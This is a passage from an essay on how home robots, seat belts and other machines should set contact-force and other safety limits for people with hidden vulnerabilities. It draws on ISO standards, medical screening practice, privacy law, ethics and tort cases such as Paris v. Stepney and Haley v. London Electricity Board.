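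The standard also allows at least twice as much force for a brief knock as for a steady squeeze, except on the head and face. In the Fraunhofer tests, healthy people tolerated 2.6 times as much force from a knock as from a squeeze at the fingertip, but only 1.2 times as much at the breastbone.

These limits are for workplaces, where an employer knows who is present and can assess their health. Home and care robots come under ISO 13482. Under its 2014 edition, makers should consider users' differing physical conditions when they look for hazards, but the standard has no table of contact limits for frail people. A maker who uses the industrial limits for a home robot therefore applies data from healthy adults to everyone in the house. The revised ISO 13482, or IEC 63682, a separate draft standard for household robots, could at least require makers to state which health conditions their limits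 cover.

### Four ways to set the default

A stricter force limit affects speed in a simple way. ISO's model treats the robot and the body part as two masses, with the tissue between them acting as a spring. The tissue feels the greatest force when the spring is fully compressed, which gives:

maximum speed = force limit × √((1 ÷ robot's mass + 1 ÷ body part's mass) ÷ stiffness of the tissue)

Halving the force limit halves the allowed speed. If the person is trapped and can't recoil, the body part behaves as if its mass were infinite, so the term 1 ÷ body part's mass drops to zero and the speed has to fall further.

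For the robot arm that Zanella and colleagues analysed, the average permitted speed is 1.55 metres per second if only the chest is within reach and the person is free to recoil. Suppose the makers are considering a strict limit of half the ordinary force, which would reduce the average speed to 0.77 metres per second. The table applies four policies to the 1,000 people over 50 from the earlier calculation, of whom 126 have osteoporosis. It assumes that the robot judges age perfectly and that one person in five can show a normal bone scan.

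| Policy | Speed near the 55-year-old woman | Average time for the same movement | People with osteoporosis under the ordinary limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit for everyone | 0.77 m/s | 2 times as long | 0 |
| Strict limit, relaxed for people with a normal bone scan | 0.77 m/s | 1.8 times as long | 0 |
| Ordinary limit, made stricter for people who look 65 or over | 1.55 m/s | 1.45 times as long | 46 |
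| Strict limit in care homes only | 1.55 m/s | Unchanged at home, 2 times as long in a care home | 126 at home |

**One strict limit for everyone** needs no camera and covers everyone, but it makes the robot slower and less useful. The robot must exert 66 newtons to take even a tenth of the woman's weight as she stands up. Behrens and Pliske's limit of 100 newtons for steady pressure on the forearm muscle would allow that, but half that limit would not. The slowdown also multiplies with other cautious assumptions. If the robot must already assume that it could hit a trapped person's face, it can move at only 0.10 metres per second. Halving that speed would increase the time it takes to pass someone a cup across one metre from 10 seconds to 20.

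**A strict default relaxed on evidence** depends on how reliable the evidence is. A bone scan is informative but doesn't rule out weak bones. The robot would also have to recognise the person reliably, so that it didn't apply a host's looser limit to a guest. The policy saves little time because few people have a recent scan.

A maker might instead accept a youthful appearance as the evidence. The robot would then relax its strict limit for everyone who looks under 65, which gives each person the same limit as the third policy in the table. The two policies differ when the robot can't see properly. If a dirty lens or a dark hallway obscures its view, a robot with a strict default becomes gentler, while one with an ordinary default stops giving the 80-year-old neighbour extra protection.

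With **an ordinary default with protective-only adjustment**, the safety of the 46 people whom the robot misses depends on the ordinary limit. If the makers took that limit straight from data on healthy volunteers, they have no evidence that it is safe for these 46 people.

**Limits set by place** are based on who usually lives there rather than on guesses about individuals. They suit a care home, where half the residents may be frail and a wrong guess is likely. A strict limit there also protects residents whose frailty doesn't show, though it slows the robot around the staff. But most people with osteoporosis live in ordinary homes, where this policy doesn't protect them.

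The figures from Zanella and colleagues suggest that makers should set a strict force limit for everyone and gain speed from a better estimate of the arm's mass and better knowledge of the room, rather than keep the ordinary limit and guess at the condition of people's bones. With a crude mass estimate and the assumption that the person might be trapped, the robot's speed at the chest is only 27% of the 1.55 metres per second. If makers calculated the mass properly and could rule out trapping, they could halve the force limit for everyone and the robot could still move at 50%, nearly twice as fast. To rule out trapping, the robot must know where the walls and furniture are, and Zanella and colleagues note that most industrial installations don't yet have perception good enough for that. Walls and furniture are at least visible to a camera, unlike osteoporosis.

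### A precedent in infection control

Hospitals faced a similar choice in the 1980s. Staff could catch HIV or hepatitis B from a patient's blood, but many infected patients looked well and didn't know they were infected. Staff at a Baltimore emergency department were unaware of most of the HIV infections that researchers found by testing patients. If staff had taken extra care only around patients who seemed likely to be infected, they would have been exposed to infection from the others.

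In 1987, the CDC advised health workers to treat every patient's blood as if it were infectious. It reasoned that a medical history and examination can't reliably identify everyone with a blood-borne infection. Under these "universal precautions", staff wear gloves whenever they might touch blood, add masks and eye protection when it might splash, and don't put caps back on used needles.

Infections among staff fell steeply. Hepatitis B infections among US health workers dropped from about 17,000 in 1983 to 400 in 1995, although vaccination probably caused most of the drop. Between 1985 and 2013, CDC confirmed 58 cases of HIV caught at work, only one of them after 1999. Safer needles, prompt treatment after accidents, and better treatment for patients, which lowers the amount of virus in their blood, also helped. More direct evidence comes from a US hospital where doctors recorded their contact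 with blood. Direct contacts fell by about half after the precautions began, but the study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so other changes may have contributed.

Gloves cost little and barely slow a nurse down, whereas a strict contact limit slows every movement a robot makes. Treating everyone as possibly affected is therefore harder to justify when setting a robot's speed than when requiring gloves in a hospital. It is easiest to justify for measures that add almost no expense or delay, such as shielding a magnet, padding the arm, or keeping a lamp within the flash limits.

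Since 1996, US guidance for hospitals has combined standard precautions for every patient with additional ones for patients with a known or suspected infection, such as a separate room for someone with tuberculosis. This protective-only adjustment works because the standard level already assumes that any patient might be infected, so a nurse still wears gloves when a diagnosis has been missed.

### Why no seat belt is safest for everyone

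All four policies assume that the makers know which limit is stricter, but the limits for a seat belt can't be ranked this way. A belt that gives way at a lower force presses less hard on weak ribs, but it lets the body travel further forward, towards the steering wheel.

A simplified calculation shows the trade-off between the force on a driver's ribs and how far she moves forward. Suppose there is no airbag, the shoulder belt alone has to stop her 35-kilogram upper body, and her chest is 0.3 metres from the wheel. In a crash at 28 kilometres per hour, her upper body carries about 1,060 joules. If the front of the car crumples by 0.3 metres, a stiff belt that holds her almost still in her seat has to pull with about 3,500 newtons. A soft belt that gives way at 2,000 newtons stops her over 0.53 metres, so she moves 0.23 metres forward inside the car and stops just short of the wheel.

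At 45 kilometres per hour, she has about 2,730 joules of kinetic energy, and the car crumples by perhaps 0.5 metres. A belt that gives way at 4,000 newtons stops her over 0.68 metres, so she moves 0.18 metres forward inside the car. The soft belt would need 1.37 metres to stop her, but she has only 0.8 metres, so she hits the wheel at nearly 30 kilometres per hour. The BOSCOS simulations showed the same reversal between these two speeds.

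If the car wrongly treats the 55-year-old woman as fragile in a fast crash, its extra gentleness could injure her. Allowing only protective adjustments can't prevent this, because neither raising nor lowering the limit is reliably protective. The designer has to estimate total harm at each setting, including harm to the head, and accept that the best setting for one person will be worse for another.

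The multi-adaptive belt that Volvo developed for its EX60 electric car has 11 force settings, up from three in its predecessor. The car chooses a setting based on the occupant's height, weight, body shape and seating position, and the direction and speed of the crash. In Volvo's examples, a large person in a severe crash gets a higher force to protect the head, while a smaller person in a milder crash gets a lower one to protect the ribs. The car doesn't measure bone strength, so the woman with osteoporosis gets the same belt force as a healthy woman of her build.

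The 49-year-old with undiagnosed bone loss may still benefit, because the car also adjusts the belt to the crash. A softer belt at low speed protects her ribs whether or not anyone knows they are weak. The 20% saving in the BOSCOS simulations required only age and sex, not a bone scan. If head and chest injuries stayed low for younger people too, a car could soften the belt for everyone in slow crashes, including her.

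A home robot faces the same conflict when the woman starts to fall. Stopping her over a drop of 0.7 metres takes an average upward force of about 660 newtons, her full weight. A robot limited to 100 newtons could absorb only 70 of the fall's 460 joules, and she would hit the floor almost as hard as without it. A firm hold might crack a rib, but she might break her hip if the robot lets go. The makers need to set a separate force limit for catching a person, because the limit for accidental bumps is too low, and test it on the way people really fall.

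## Asking people to declare a condition

The man with the defibrillator could tell the robot about it. Employers and hospitals already rely on people to declare conditions that nobody can see, and their records give some idea of how often this fails and what other safeguards are needed.

### Declarations at work

The European Union's *Directive 2013/35/EU* (2013) covers workers exposed to electromagnetic fields, for example near welding equipment. Article 5(4) requires employers to adapt their precautions to workers at particular risk, particularly those who have declared a medical device, such as a pacemaker or an insulin pump, and pregnant workers who have told their employer. If the man worked in a factory, his employer might have to find out which fields his defibrillator can tolerate and keep him away from stronger ones.

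Even if nobody declares a condition, employers must also consider implants and pregnancy when they assess a workplace, plan how to prevent any risk to the workers concerned, and put up signs where fields are likely to exceed set levels. A worker who declares a condition gets further protection. In effect, this is a protective-only adjustment that relies on a declaration instead of a camera.

The directive protects only workers, so in a care home it would cover an assistant with a pacemaker but not residents or visitors. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, notes that employers can skip the exposure assessment for equipment intended for the public if someone has already evaluated it for public use. A care home that bought a consumer robot might therefore rely on the maker's evaluation, even for its staff.

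### Implant questions before an MRI scan

An MRI scanner's magnet can make a pacemaker malfunction, so staff ask patients about implants before letting them near it. In *MRI Screening*, Field (2018) reviewed 1,108 problems with this screening that Pennsylvania hospitals and clinics reported between 2009 and 2017. Pacemakers were the most common item involved, with 353 cases. Only five of the events caused harm.

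One MRI patient answered the screening questions when booking and again just before the scan, yet spent a few minutes in the scanner before the technician noticed a pacemaker. Other patients said they had no "implant", then mentioned a battery in their body. Plainer wording may help. MarinHealth's *MRI Screening Questionnaire* (2025), a form from a Californian hospital, asks about pacemakers and defibrillators by name, then about anything implanted that "you were not born with".

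Field's figures don't show how often the questions fail, because they don't include the number of scans. *A 3-year review of MRI safety incidents* gives a rate of one safety report for every 1,987 patients at a private provider in the UK. In 21.5% of those reports, staff found an unexpected implant or object or couldn't confirm that the scan was safe. That is about one patient in 9,200, but the true rate may be higher, since a failure that hurts nobody can easily go unnoticed.

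Doctors leave out implants too. Teo, Jen and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Analytics Dashboard for Pre–Magnetic Resonance Imaging Safety Screening* that 183 of 451 devices (41%) were missing from the forms requesting scans at a Singapore hospital. They also tested a program that searches medical records overnight for the names of devices. It found 88% of the devices in the visits it checked, but only 209 of the 451 (46%) overall, because same-day appointments and paper forms bypassed it. Staff still reviewed records by hand where the program couldn't, and interviewed patients before the scan. No patient came to harm from a device the program had missed.

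Some hospitals add a detector that responds to magnetic metal. In 1,032 screenings of 977 patients, one such detector gave 55 correct alarms and 21 false ones, with no known misses. It works because patients stand close to it and have already emptied their pockets, unlike guests in a hallway.

Parents can't always answer for a child. *Unwitnessed magnet ingestion in a 5 year-old boy leading to bowel perforation* describes a boy who swallowed magnets unseen and whose bowel tore after an MRI scan. The hospital already questioned parents in writing and in person, and after the injury it began screening every child with a detector. *MRI safety* advises staff to question children both with and without a parent present.

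If a patient can't answer, staff look for the information elsewhere instead of treating the missing answer as a "no". Image Wisely, a campaign by American radiology organisations, advises asking a relative and checking medical records and earlier scans. Field adds that staff can look for scars when they have no reliable history and the scan can't wait.

### The pregnancy question before an X-ray

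French law requires both the doctor who requests an X-ray and the one who performs it to check whether a woman of childbearing age might be pregnant. *Ionising radiation* (2021), a bulletin from ASN, then France's nuclear safety regulator, reports that about 200 women a year nevertheless have a scan or treatment that exposes the uterus to radiation before anyone knows they are pregnant. That is about one in 5,000 pregnancies. The regulator's successor, ASNR (2026), counted 110 such cases in 2025, 91 of them in CT scanning, but this figure excludes nuclear medicine and radiation treatment.

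To find how often the question fails, researchers would need to know how many women were unknowingly pregnant when staff asked them. The figure of one in 5,000 doesn't measure the failure rate, because most pregnant women never have such a scan. Diagnostic scans usually give doses too low to cause malformations.

Sometimes a patient declares a possible pregnancy and nobody acts on it. In a case that came to light in November 2019, a 22-year-old woman had written on her consent form that she might be pregnant. Two radiographers were operating the CT scanner, and each thought the other had read the form. The embryo received about 30 milligrays. The centre now assigns one radiographer to each routine patient from start to finish, and in urgent cases both read the form.

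A woman's statement that she isn't pregnant has become more reliable, perhaps because home tests have improved. *A is for aphorism* cites a 1989 study in an American emergency department, in which 7% of women who said there was no chance of pregnancy were pregnant. In similar studies from 2006 and 2008, the figures were 0.3% and zero. CDC's *How To Be Reasonably Certain that a Patient Is Not Pregnant* describes a set of questions whose negative results are right 99 to 100% of the time.

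Those percentages look better than they are, because most women who answer aren't pregnant. In *Excluding pregnancy among women initiating antiretroviral therapy*, nurses put a six-question checklist to 534 women starting HIV treatment, then gave them a urine test:

| | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist couldn't rule out pregnancy | 20 | 314 | 334 |
| Checklist ruled out pregnancy | 2 | 198 | 200 |
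| Total | 22 | 512 | 534 |

When the checklist ruled out pregnancy, it was right 99% of the time, but telling every woman she wasn't pregnant would have been right 96% of the time. It missed two of the 22 pregnancies and failed to rule out pregnancy in 61% of the women who weren't pregnant.

Social rules can prevent the question altogether. According to *Multiphase abdomen-pelvis CT in women of childbearing potential (WOCBP)*, hospital policy in Qatar was not to ask unmarried, divorced or widowed women about pregnancy before a scan. Even where staff do ask, findings from clinics are unlikely to apply to community programmes, according to *Ruling out early trimester pregnancy when implementing community-based deworming programs*. A robot that asked guests in a home about their last period would probably get even less reliable answers.

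The usual back-up to asking is a test. At the hospital in *Detection of unrecognized pregnancy prior to a fluoroscopy‐guided interventional procedure*, staff ask about pregnancy one to three days beforehand, ask again on arrival, and then test the urine of eligible patients. Abushouk, Sanei Taheri and colleagues (2017) explain in *Pregnancy Screening before Diagnostic Radiography in Emergency Department* that European guidance is to treat a woman as pregnant if staff can't rule it out. A home robot can't do a urine test, but its makers can design it to treat a person as having a condition if it can't rule that condition out.

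The wording of the question also matters. NHS Scotland's *SCIN MRI Checklist* (2024) asks whether there is "any possibility" of pregnancy. If the 29-year-old visitor's period is a week late, she could truthfully say that she isn't pregnant as far as she knows, but she might answer yes to the checklist's question.

### The Sunflower lanyard

People with a hidden disability can also signal that they may need help without saying why. The Hidden Disabilities Sunflower is a green lanyard patterned with sunflowers, introduced at London's Gatwick Airport in 2016. Staff at participating places learn to recognise it and offer the wearer more time or help. By July 2020, every British railway company had adopted the scheme. Airports in more than 20 countries now take part, and in 2023 Brazil made the sunflower its national symbol for hidden disabilities.

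The company behind the scheme has distributed more than three million lanyards, which shows demand but doesn't show that wearers get better treatment. There seems to be no controlled comparison of how staff treat the same people with and without a lanyard.

People who wear the lanyard disclose a disability to everyone nearby, including those who might pity or exploit them. In a place that doesn't take part in the scheme, they may get no help in return. The lanyard is also easy to misuse because the company doesn't require a diagnosis. Some people without a disability reportedly wore one during the COVID-19 pandemic to avoid wearing a mask, and online sellers offer counterfeits. But requiring a diagnosis would exclude people who are still waiting for one.

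A robot could probably learn to spot the pattern, but the pattern doesn't show what the wearer needs. A deaf man needs a visible warning, an autistic woman may want the robot to stop talking, and a person with epilepsy needs it to avoid fast flashes. The robot's makers would have to choose one response that is safe for everyone who wears the pattern, such as stopping further away, giving brief warnings in both sound and light, and not touching anyone without permission.

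They would also have to test how often the robot missed a lanyard under a coat or in a dark hallway. Mistaking a floral scarf for a lanyard would only waste time, as would most deliberate misuse, although somebody could hold up a lanyard to stall a delivery robot. The serious error would be to treat people without a lanyard as healthy. If about 8% of people worldwide have a hidden disability, as roughly estimated earlier, three million lanyards would be enough for only about one in 200 of them.

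### People who don't know that their condition matters

A person can know they have a condition without knowing that a nearby machine could affect it. In *Patient awareness regarding interaction of smartphones and cardiac implantable electronic devices*, Korthals, Doldi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 120 patients with cardiac implants at a German hospital and found that 58% didn't know a smartphone could interfere with their implant.

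After the questionnaire explained the risk and the precautions, 56% of patients said they would change how they used their phones, but only 33% of those who hadn't known about the risk said so. These figures imply that about nine in ten of the patients who already knew were willing. Some of the patients who didn't say they would change may have reasonably judged that such a small risk wasn't worth the trouble.

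If the robot asked the man, "Is there anything about your health I should know?", he might not think of his defibrillator. He would be much more likely to mention it if the robot asked whether he had a pacemaker, a defibrillator or anything else with a battery in his body. The robot should ask about a fact he knows, and its makers should work out the risk. The robot doesn't have to persuade him to change his habits, because it can keep its own magnets away from his chest.

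### Five ways to tell a machine

The table compares five ways for people to tell a robot what they need.

| | Bystanders | Visitors | Children | People who don't know their condition | People who don't know it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot asks aloud | Mostly missed | Reached, but others may overhear | May not know the answer | Missed | Reached if it names the condition |
| Household profile | Missed | Missed | Reached through a parent | Missed | Reached if the form names the condition |
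| Phone or wearable signal | Reached if they have set it up | Reached if they have set it up | Mostly missed | Missed | Reached if the phone checks for them |
| Badge | Reached if visible | Reached if visible | Reached if a parent provides one | Mostly missed | Mostly missed |
| Request for gentler handling | Reached if they know they can ask | Reached | Reached if they can ask | Reached only if they feel vulnerable | Missed |

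Asking aloud suits practical questions, such as whether someone wants an arm to lean on, but a guest may not want to answer medical questions about her bones in front of the family. A household profile lets people answer privately and in detail, but it can be dangerous if the robot applies a resident's settings to a guest.

A phone signal would be more private if the robot broadcast its hazards, for example that its gripper contains a magnet strong enough to affect an implant from 14 centimetres away. The man's phone would check them against a medical profile that never leaves the phone, and reply only "keep your gripper 30 centimetres from my chest". He wouldn't need to know that magnets are a risk to him. Manufacturers would have to agree on a common format, and the phone would have to change its identifier often so that nobody could track him by it. Someone could still guess from the reply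 that he has an implant, unless many other people's phones sent the same one.

People can ask for gentler handling without giving a diagnosis or explanation. The 80-year-old neighbour could ask because he bruises easily, and a healthy teenager could ask because robots make her nervous. But "gentler" has to mean something specific, such as approaching more slowly and not touching the person, and it wouldn't keep a magnet away from the man's chest.

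None of the five methods helps the 55-year-old woman with osteoporosis. She feels well and, like most people with the condition, has not been diagnosed, so she has nothing to declare.

### Privacy limits on asking and guessing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts both asking people about their health and inferring it from what they do. It bans the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. For a home robot, the most likely exception is explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, so the robot shouldn't refuse to bring tea to a guest who won't answer health questions. Another exception, for protecting someone's life, applies only when the person is unable to consent.

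The GDPR exempts purely private household activity, which may include a family keeping notes about its own members on its own robot. It still applies to the robot's maker if the maker collects those notes on its servers.

Makers can't avoid these rules by guessing a person's condition instead of asking about it. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The Court ruled that a partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules for sensitive data apply. In 2024, it held that online orders for non-prescription medicines are health data, even though the buyer might be ordering for someone else.

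By the same reasoning, a robot that labels a guest "probably frail" because of how she walks is very likely processing health data, even if the guess is wrong. EU data protection authorities advise that footage of a person in a wheelchair isn't automatically sensitive data, but becomes so when someone uses it to deduce the person's health. Passers-by are a particular difficulty because a delivery robot may classify them before they have a chance to consent.

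Even a log that records no diagnoses can reveal them. If the robot records that it used its gentlest limit for one named resident and nobody else, anyone who reads the log can guess why. A maker needs an audit to find out whom its scheme misses, but the audit would therefore need consent too, and the maker should store the data under codes instead of names.

Onlookers can make the same guess without reading anything. Suppose 38 of 1,000 people over 50 declare osteoporosis, and the robot is gentler only with them. Anyone who sees it slow down then knows that the person has declared the disease. If another 262 people choose gentler handling because they prefer it, only 38 of the 300 people handled gently, or 13%, have declared osteoporosis. Applying the same strict limit to everyone reveals nothing about who has declared it.

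### A design for one household robot

Suppose the makers of the home robot use what hospitals have learned and begin with the hazards they can remove for everybody. The robot has a gripper without magnets, shielded motors, a lamp that never flashes more than three times a second, a fixed cap on bath temperature, and one strict default limit on force. Declaring a condition can add restrictions but never remove them, so someone who mistakenly answers "no" still has the default protection.

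During set-up, each adult resident answers a few questions privately on a screen, and parents answer for children. The questions name conditions in plain words and explain why each one matters. "Not sure" counts as yes. The robot stores an instruction instead of a diagnosis, such as "don't grip the left side of the chest", and asks residents every six months whether anything has changed. A resident can leave a sealed note about medicines, which the robot releases only to an ambulance crew.

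Where it can, the robot applies every resident's restrictions to everyone in the house. A rule against gripping the left side of the chest, for example, hardly limits the robot, because it has no need to grip anyone there. This approach also protects a guest with an implant, hides which resident made the request, and still works if the robot mistakes one person for another. Some needs conflict, such as when one resident wants silence and another is blind and depends on spoken warnings. The robot then has to know whom it is with, and a resident could wear a small tag that identifies them.

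The robot doesn't ask visitors about their health. It tells each of them, in speech and on its screen, that they can ask it to keep its distance or not touch them, and that they needn't say why. They can also ask by holding up a palm, which helps children and people who don't speak the language. Before it touches anyone, it says what it is about to do and waits for a yes.

| Person | What they tell the robot | What protects them |
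|---|---|---|
| 55-year-old woman with undiagnosed osteoporosis | Nothing | Strict default limit |
| 80-year-old neighbour on apixaban | "No touching, please" | Strict default limit, and no grip that could bruise him |
| Man with a defibrillator | He has a device with a battery in his chest | Gripper without magnets, and no grip near the device |
| 29-year-old visitor, five weeks pregnant | Nothing | Cap on bath temperature |
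| Deaf man | He needs visible warnings | A light that flashes once a second, and a robot that stops if he doesn't react |

Suppose the robot brings tea to a guest in an armchair, and she doesn't answer. It stays a metre away and repeats the offer once, using a light as well as speech. If she still doesn't respond after ten seconds, it puts the tea on a table and tells a resident. It would do the same whether she was asleep, deaf, ignoring it or having a quiet seizure, but the resident can check which. If she were lying on the floor, it would call a resident and then an ambulance, and wouldn't try to lift her.

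Not answering is more dangerous if the robot is already holding the person up. Letting go could cause a fall, so the robot keeps supporting them, moves with them if they jerk, and lowers them onto a chair. It therefore offers physical support only on level ground with a chair within reach.

The French radiographers' mistake suggests one last check before the robot is sold. The makers should enter each possible answer and measure whether the arm's movements change, because a resident's declaration is useless if the robot records it but moves the same way.

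## Who bears the risk and who is responsible

Even a careful design leaves some risk. Suppose the home robot turns in a narrow hallway and bumps the 55-year-old woman with osteoporosis, who falls and breaks her hip. The force was within the limit its makers set for everyone. Whether they treated her fairly depends on how they chose that limit, but any duty to compensate her depends on which law applies.

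### The case for unequal limits

The same limit doesn't protect everyone equally. If a knock injures 1 in 1,000 typical adults and 3 in 1,000 people with osteoporosis, a robot that treats both groups identically exposes the second to three times the risk. To equalise the risk, it has to be gentler with people who have osteoporosis. Doctors reason the same way when they give a toddler a smaller dose of a drug than they would give an adult.

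Supporters of grading can add that helping some people is better than helping no one. A lifeguard who can see only one of two drowning swimmers should still rescue that one. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a related "levelling-down objection" to valuing equality for its own sake, that making one person worse off can increase equality without benefiting anyone. If the robot stopped being gentle with the 80-year-old neighbour because it can't recognise the woman's osteoporosis, it would treat both people alike without making either safer.

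### The case against

Under a graded scheme, a person's protection depends on how vulnerable they look. Two women may have equally weak bones, but the robot will be gentler only with the one who stoops. The other bears the remaining risk, probably without knowing it. She may even be less careful around the robot if it is advertised as adapting to each person.

People who merely look old also lose out. Among the 1,000 people over 50 in the earlier calculation, the age rule put 370 without osteoporosis under the strict limit. The robot is slower for them, and everyone in the room can see that it has classed them as frail. Supporters can reply that waiting longer for a cup of tea is a much smaller harm than a broken hip, but the limit also stops a fit 70-year-old from putting much weight on the robot's arm, and some people will fall while getting up without that help.

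### Whether "better than no one" survives looser limits

The lifeguard argument holds for an adjustment that only adds protection. The robot is gentler with the 80 people the age rule identifies, and the 46 it misses are as safe as before.

The argument fails if the scheme also loosens the limit for people who look robust. With the invented risks used earlier, the strict limit prevents about eight injuries a year among the 80, while the looser limit causes about nine more among the 46. The makers could be gentle with the 80 without changing the limit for the 46, so they are like a lifeguard who rescues one swimmer and needlessly takes away the other's float. This objection holds even if the scheme meets the break-even condition and reduces total injuries, because the looser limit contributes nothing to that reduction.

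The looser limit allows the robot to move faster, and there is a reasonable argument for accepting some risk in return. A woman aged 50 to 64 who has never had a bone scan has roughly a 13% chance of having osteoporosis. On the same invented figures, the looser limit adds two injuries per 10,000 contacts if she has it. From her point of view, the expected extra risk from osteoporosis is 0.13 × 2, or 0.26 injuries per 10,000 contacts. She might accept that for a faster robot, much as people accept the risks of driving.

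But she can accept the risk only if someone tells her about it, and her guests would face it without having chosen the robot. The argument therefore supports letting an informed owner choose a faster setting for her own use, preferably after a bone scan, but not letting a camera choose it for her.

### Goodin and Luna on vulnerability

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that people owe more to their children, patients or clients than to strangers because a child's or patient's interests depend so heavily on what the parent or doctor does. On his account, the duty grows stronger as the dependence increases. A common alternative explanation is that people took on these duties voluntarily, for instance by making a promise.

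The robot's makers have promised nothing to a dinner guest, but the limit they choose largely determines how hard the robot can hit her. On Goodin's account, they have a duty to protect her even if they can't tell her apart from other guests. Their duty to the woman with undiagnosed osteoporosis may be especially strong because, unlike the neighbour on apixaban, she doesn't know she has a reason to ask the robot to keep its distance.

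Dependence alone doesn't determine who should pay for an injury, because she also depends on other people. Her doctor could have ordered a bone scan, and her host could have removed the rug she tripped on. Goodin's principle gives the largest share of the duty to whoever can do most to protect her, which is the maker in the case of the robot arm's force.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna objects to labelling whole groups as vulnerable. In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009), she describes vulnerability as layers that circumstances can add or remove. In her example, being a woman doesn't in itself make someone vulnerable, but living in a country that denies women reproductive rights adds a layer, and poverty adds another.

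For the woman in the hallway, weak bones are one layer of vulnerability. Standing on one leg to put on a shoe adds another, and doing so at the top of the stairs adds a third. The robot can't see that her bones are weak, but it can see the other two layers and wait until she has both feet on the floor.

In later work, Luna gives priority to layers that can set off a cascade of further harm. Being easy to knock over is one such layer, because a fall can lead to a broken hip, then weeks in bed, weaker legs and another fall. A designer applying her approach could have the machine grade situations, which it can often do with a camera, before trying to grade people. But the approach doesn't determine what the contact limit should be, and the woman has bone loss in every situation.

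### The disability-rights case on self-driving cars

Disability advocates have raised similar concerns about self-driving cars. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for the US Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, describes how a researcher tested one system with images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The system didn't recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the junction, where it would have hit her. The researcher objected and was told that the system would improve once it had been trained on more images of people in wheelchairs.

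Moura calls this evidence anecdotal, and a single test can't show how often such failures occur. But it does show that a machine can fail before any grading, because it can't choose a limit for someone it doesn't recognise as a person. Moura blames the habit of treating disabled people as "edge cases", and warns developers to think carefully before removing unusual people from their data as outliers. The experiments behind today's contact limits similarly excluded volunteers with osteoporosis or heart disease, though for a good reason.

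The brief also opposes letting a car use people's health or estimated chance of survival to decide how to crash, which Moura argues could disproportionately harm disabled people. Collecting more data about disability is also risky, because others could use the data to discriminate, and disabled people are often easy to identify even in anonymised records.

These arguments support parts of the cases for and against grading. Moura wants machines to recognise disabled people and designers to test for their safety, including with crash dummies that represent them. But a machine that labels each person's health creates the kind of record Moura warns about. Testing a single default limit on a wide range of bodies would meet the demand for safety tests without creating such a record.

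### Choosing a victim and being gentle with one person

A well-known German rule seems at first to forbid all grading. In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 guidelines for self-driving cars in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017). According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, one guideline forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Germany added a similar ban to its road traffic law in 2021.

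The rule concerns choices between victims. The law firm Bird & Bird describes it as a ban on prioritising the people involved by their personal characteristics. If a car can't avoid hitting one of two people, the rule forbids it from choosing the older one on the grounds that she has fewer years left. A seat belt that presses less hard on an older passenger's ribs doesn't move the danger to anyone else, so the reason for the rule doesn't apply.

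A home robot could still face such a choice. Suppose it is carrying a heavy pot and can't stop in time, with the neighbour on its left and the woman with osteoporosis on its right. If it turned towards whoever looked more robust, it would hit the woman. It would be choosing a victim by physical constitution, which the German rule forbids cars to do, and it would also be wrong about her bones. The makers can avoid this by having the robot brake and not use its frailty estimates to decide which way to turn.

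### How far liability extends

When a court decides whether the makers must pay for the woman's broken hip, it may have to decide separately whether they did anything wrong and, if so, how much of the injury they must pay for.

English and American courts generally follow the thin-skull rule, under which someone who wrongfully injures another person must pay for the whole injury, even if the victim's hidden weakness made it far worse than anyone would have expected.

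A classic example is an 1891 Wisconsin case in which one schoolboy, Putney, lightly kicked another, Vosburg, on the leg. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Vosburg v. Putney*, Vosburg had injured the same leg about six weeks earlier, which Putney didn't know. Surgeons had to remove diseased bone from Vosburg's shin, and he never regained full use of the leg. The state's supreme court held in *Vosburg v. Putney* that a wrongdoer is liable for all the direct results of a wrongful act, whether or not he could have foreseen them. But it overturned the judgment in Vosburg's favour because the trial judge had allowed an improper question to an expert witness.

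An English court applied the rule to carelessness in *Smith v. Leech Brain* (1962). A splash of molten metal burned a factory worker's lip. The burn set off a cancer in tissue that earlier work had damaged, and he died three years later. His employer could have foreseen a burn but not a cancer, and still had to compensate his widow for his death. The judge reduced the amount because the man might have developed cancer even without the burn.

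The thin-skull rule can make a large difference to what a maker pays. Suppose a fault in the robot makes 1,000 people over 50 fall, 126 of whom have osteoporosis. If 3% of those with osteoporosis and 1% of the others break a bone (invented rates), there are about 12.5 fractures, compared with 10 if everyone had healthy bones. Under the rule, the maker pays for all 12.5. Without it, the injured people would bear the cost of the extra 2.5. The rule therefore gives makers a financial reason to account for osteoporosis in their designs.

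But the thin-skull rule applies only after the court has found a wrong. Putney's kick was unlawful, and Smith's employer had been careless. If the robot's ordinary touch was reasonable and still broke the woman's rib, the rule would not help her. She would first have to show that the makers should have set the robot's force limit lower.

### What care the makers owed beforehand

In *Paris v. Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered what an employer owed a worker with a known weakness. Paris worked in a council garage and had only one good eye, which the council knew. While he was hammering at a rusty bolt, a chip of metal flew into that eye and blinded him. Garages didn't usually give their workers goggles, but the judges decided by three votes to two that the council should have given Paris some. He was no more likely than his colleagues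 to have the accident, but it would do him much greater harm.

This is the legal version of the argument for grading. It applies to the man who has told the robot about his defibrillator and to a care home that has a resident's diagnosis on file. A court might even decide that a maker "knew" someone was frail because its software had classed her as frail, though that would be a new kind of case.

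If makers were liable only when they knew about a person's weakness, they would have a reason to avoid learning about people's health. *Haley v. London Electricity Board* (1964) removes much of that reason. Workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and guarded it with a long-handled tool laid at a slant. A sighted person would have noticed the tool, but Haley was blind and his white stick passed over it. He tripped, fell and lost his hearing. The workmen did not know he would come by, but the House of Lords held the board liable because blind people often walk alone in London and the board should have expected one to pass. About one person in 500 there was blind, and a low, light fence would have protected Haley.

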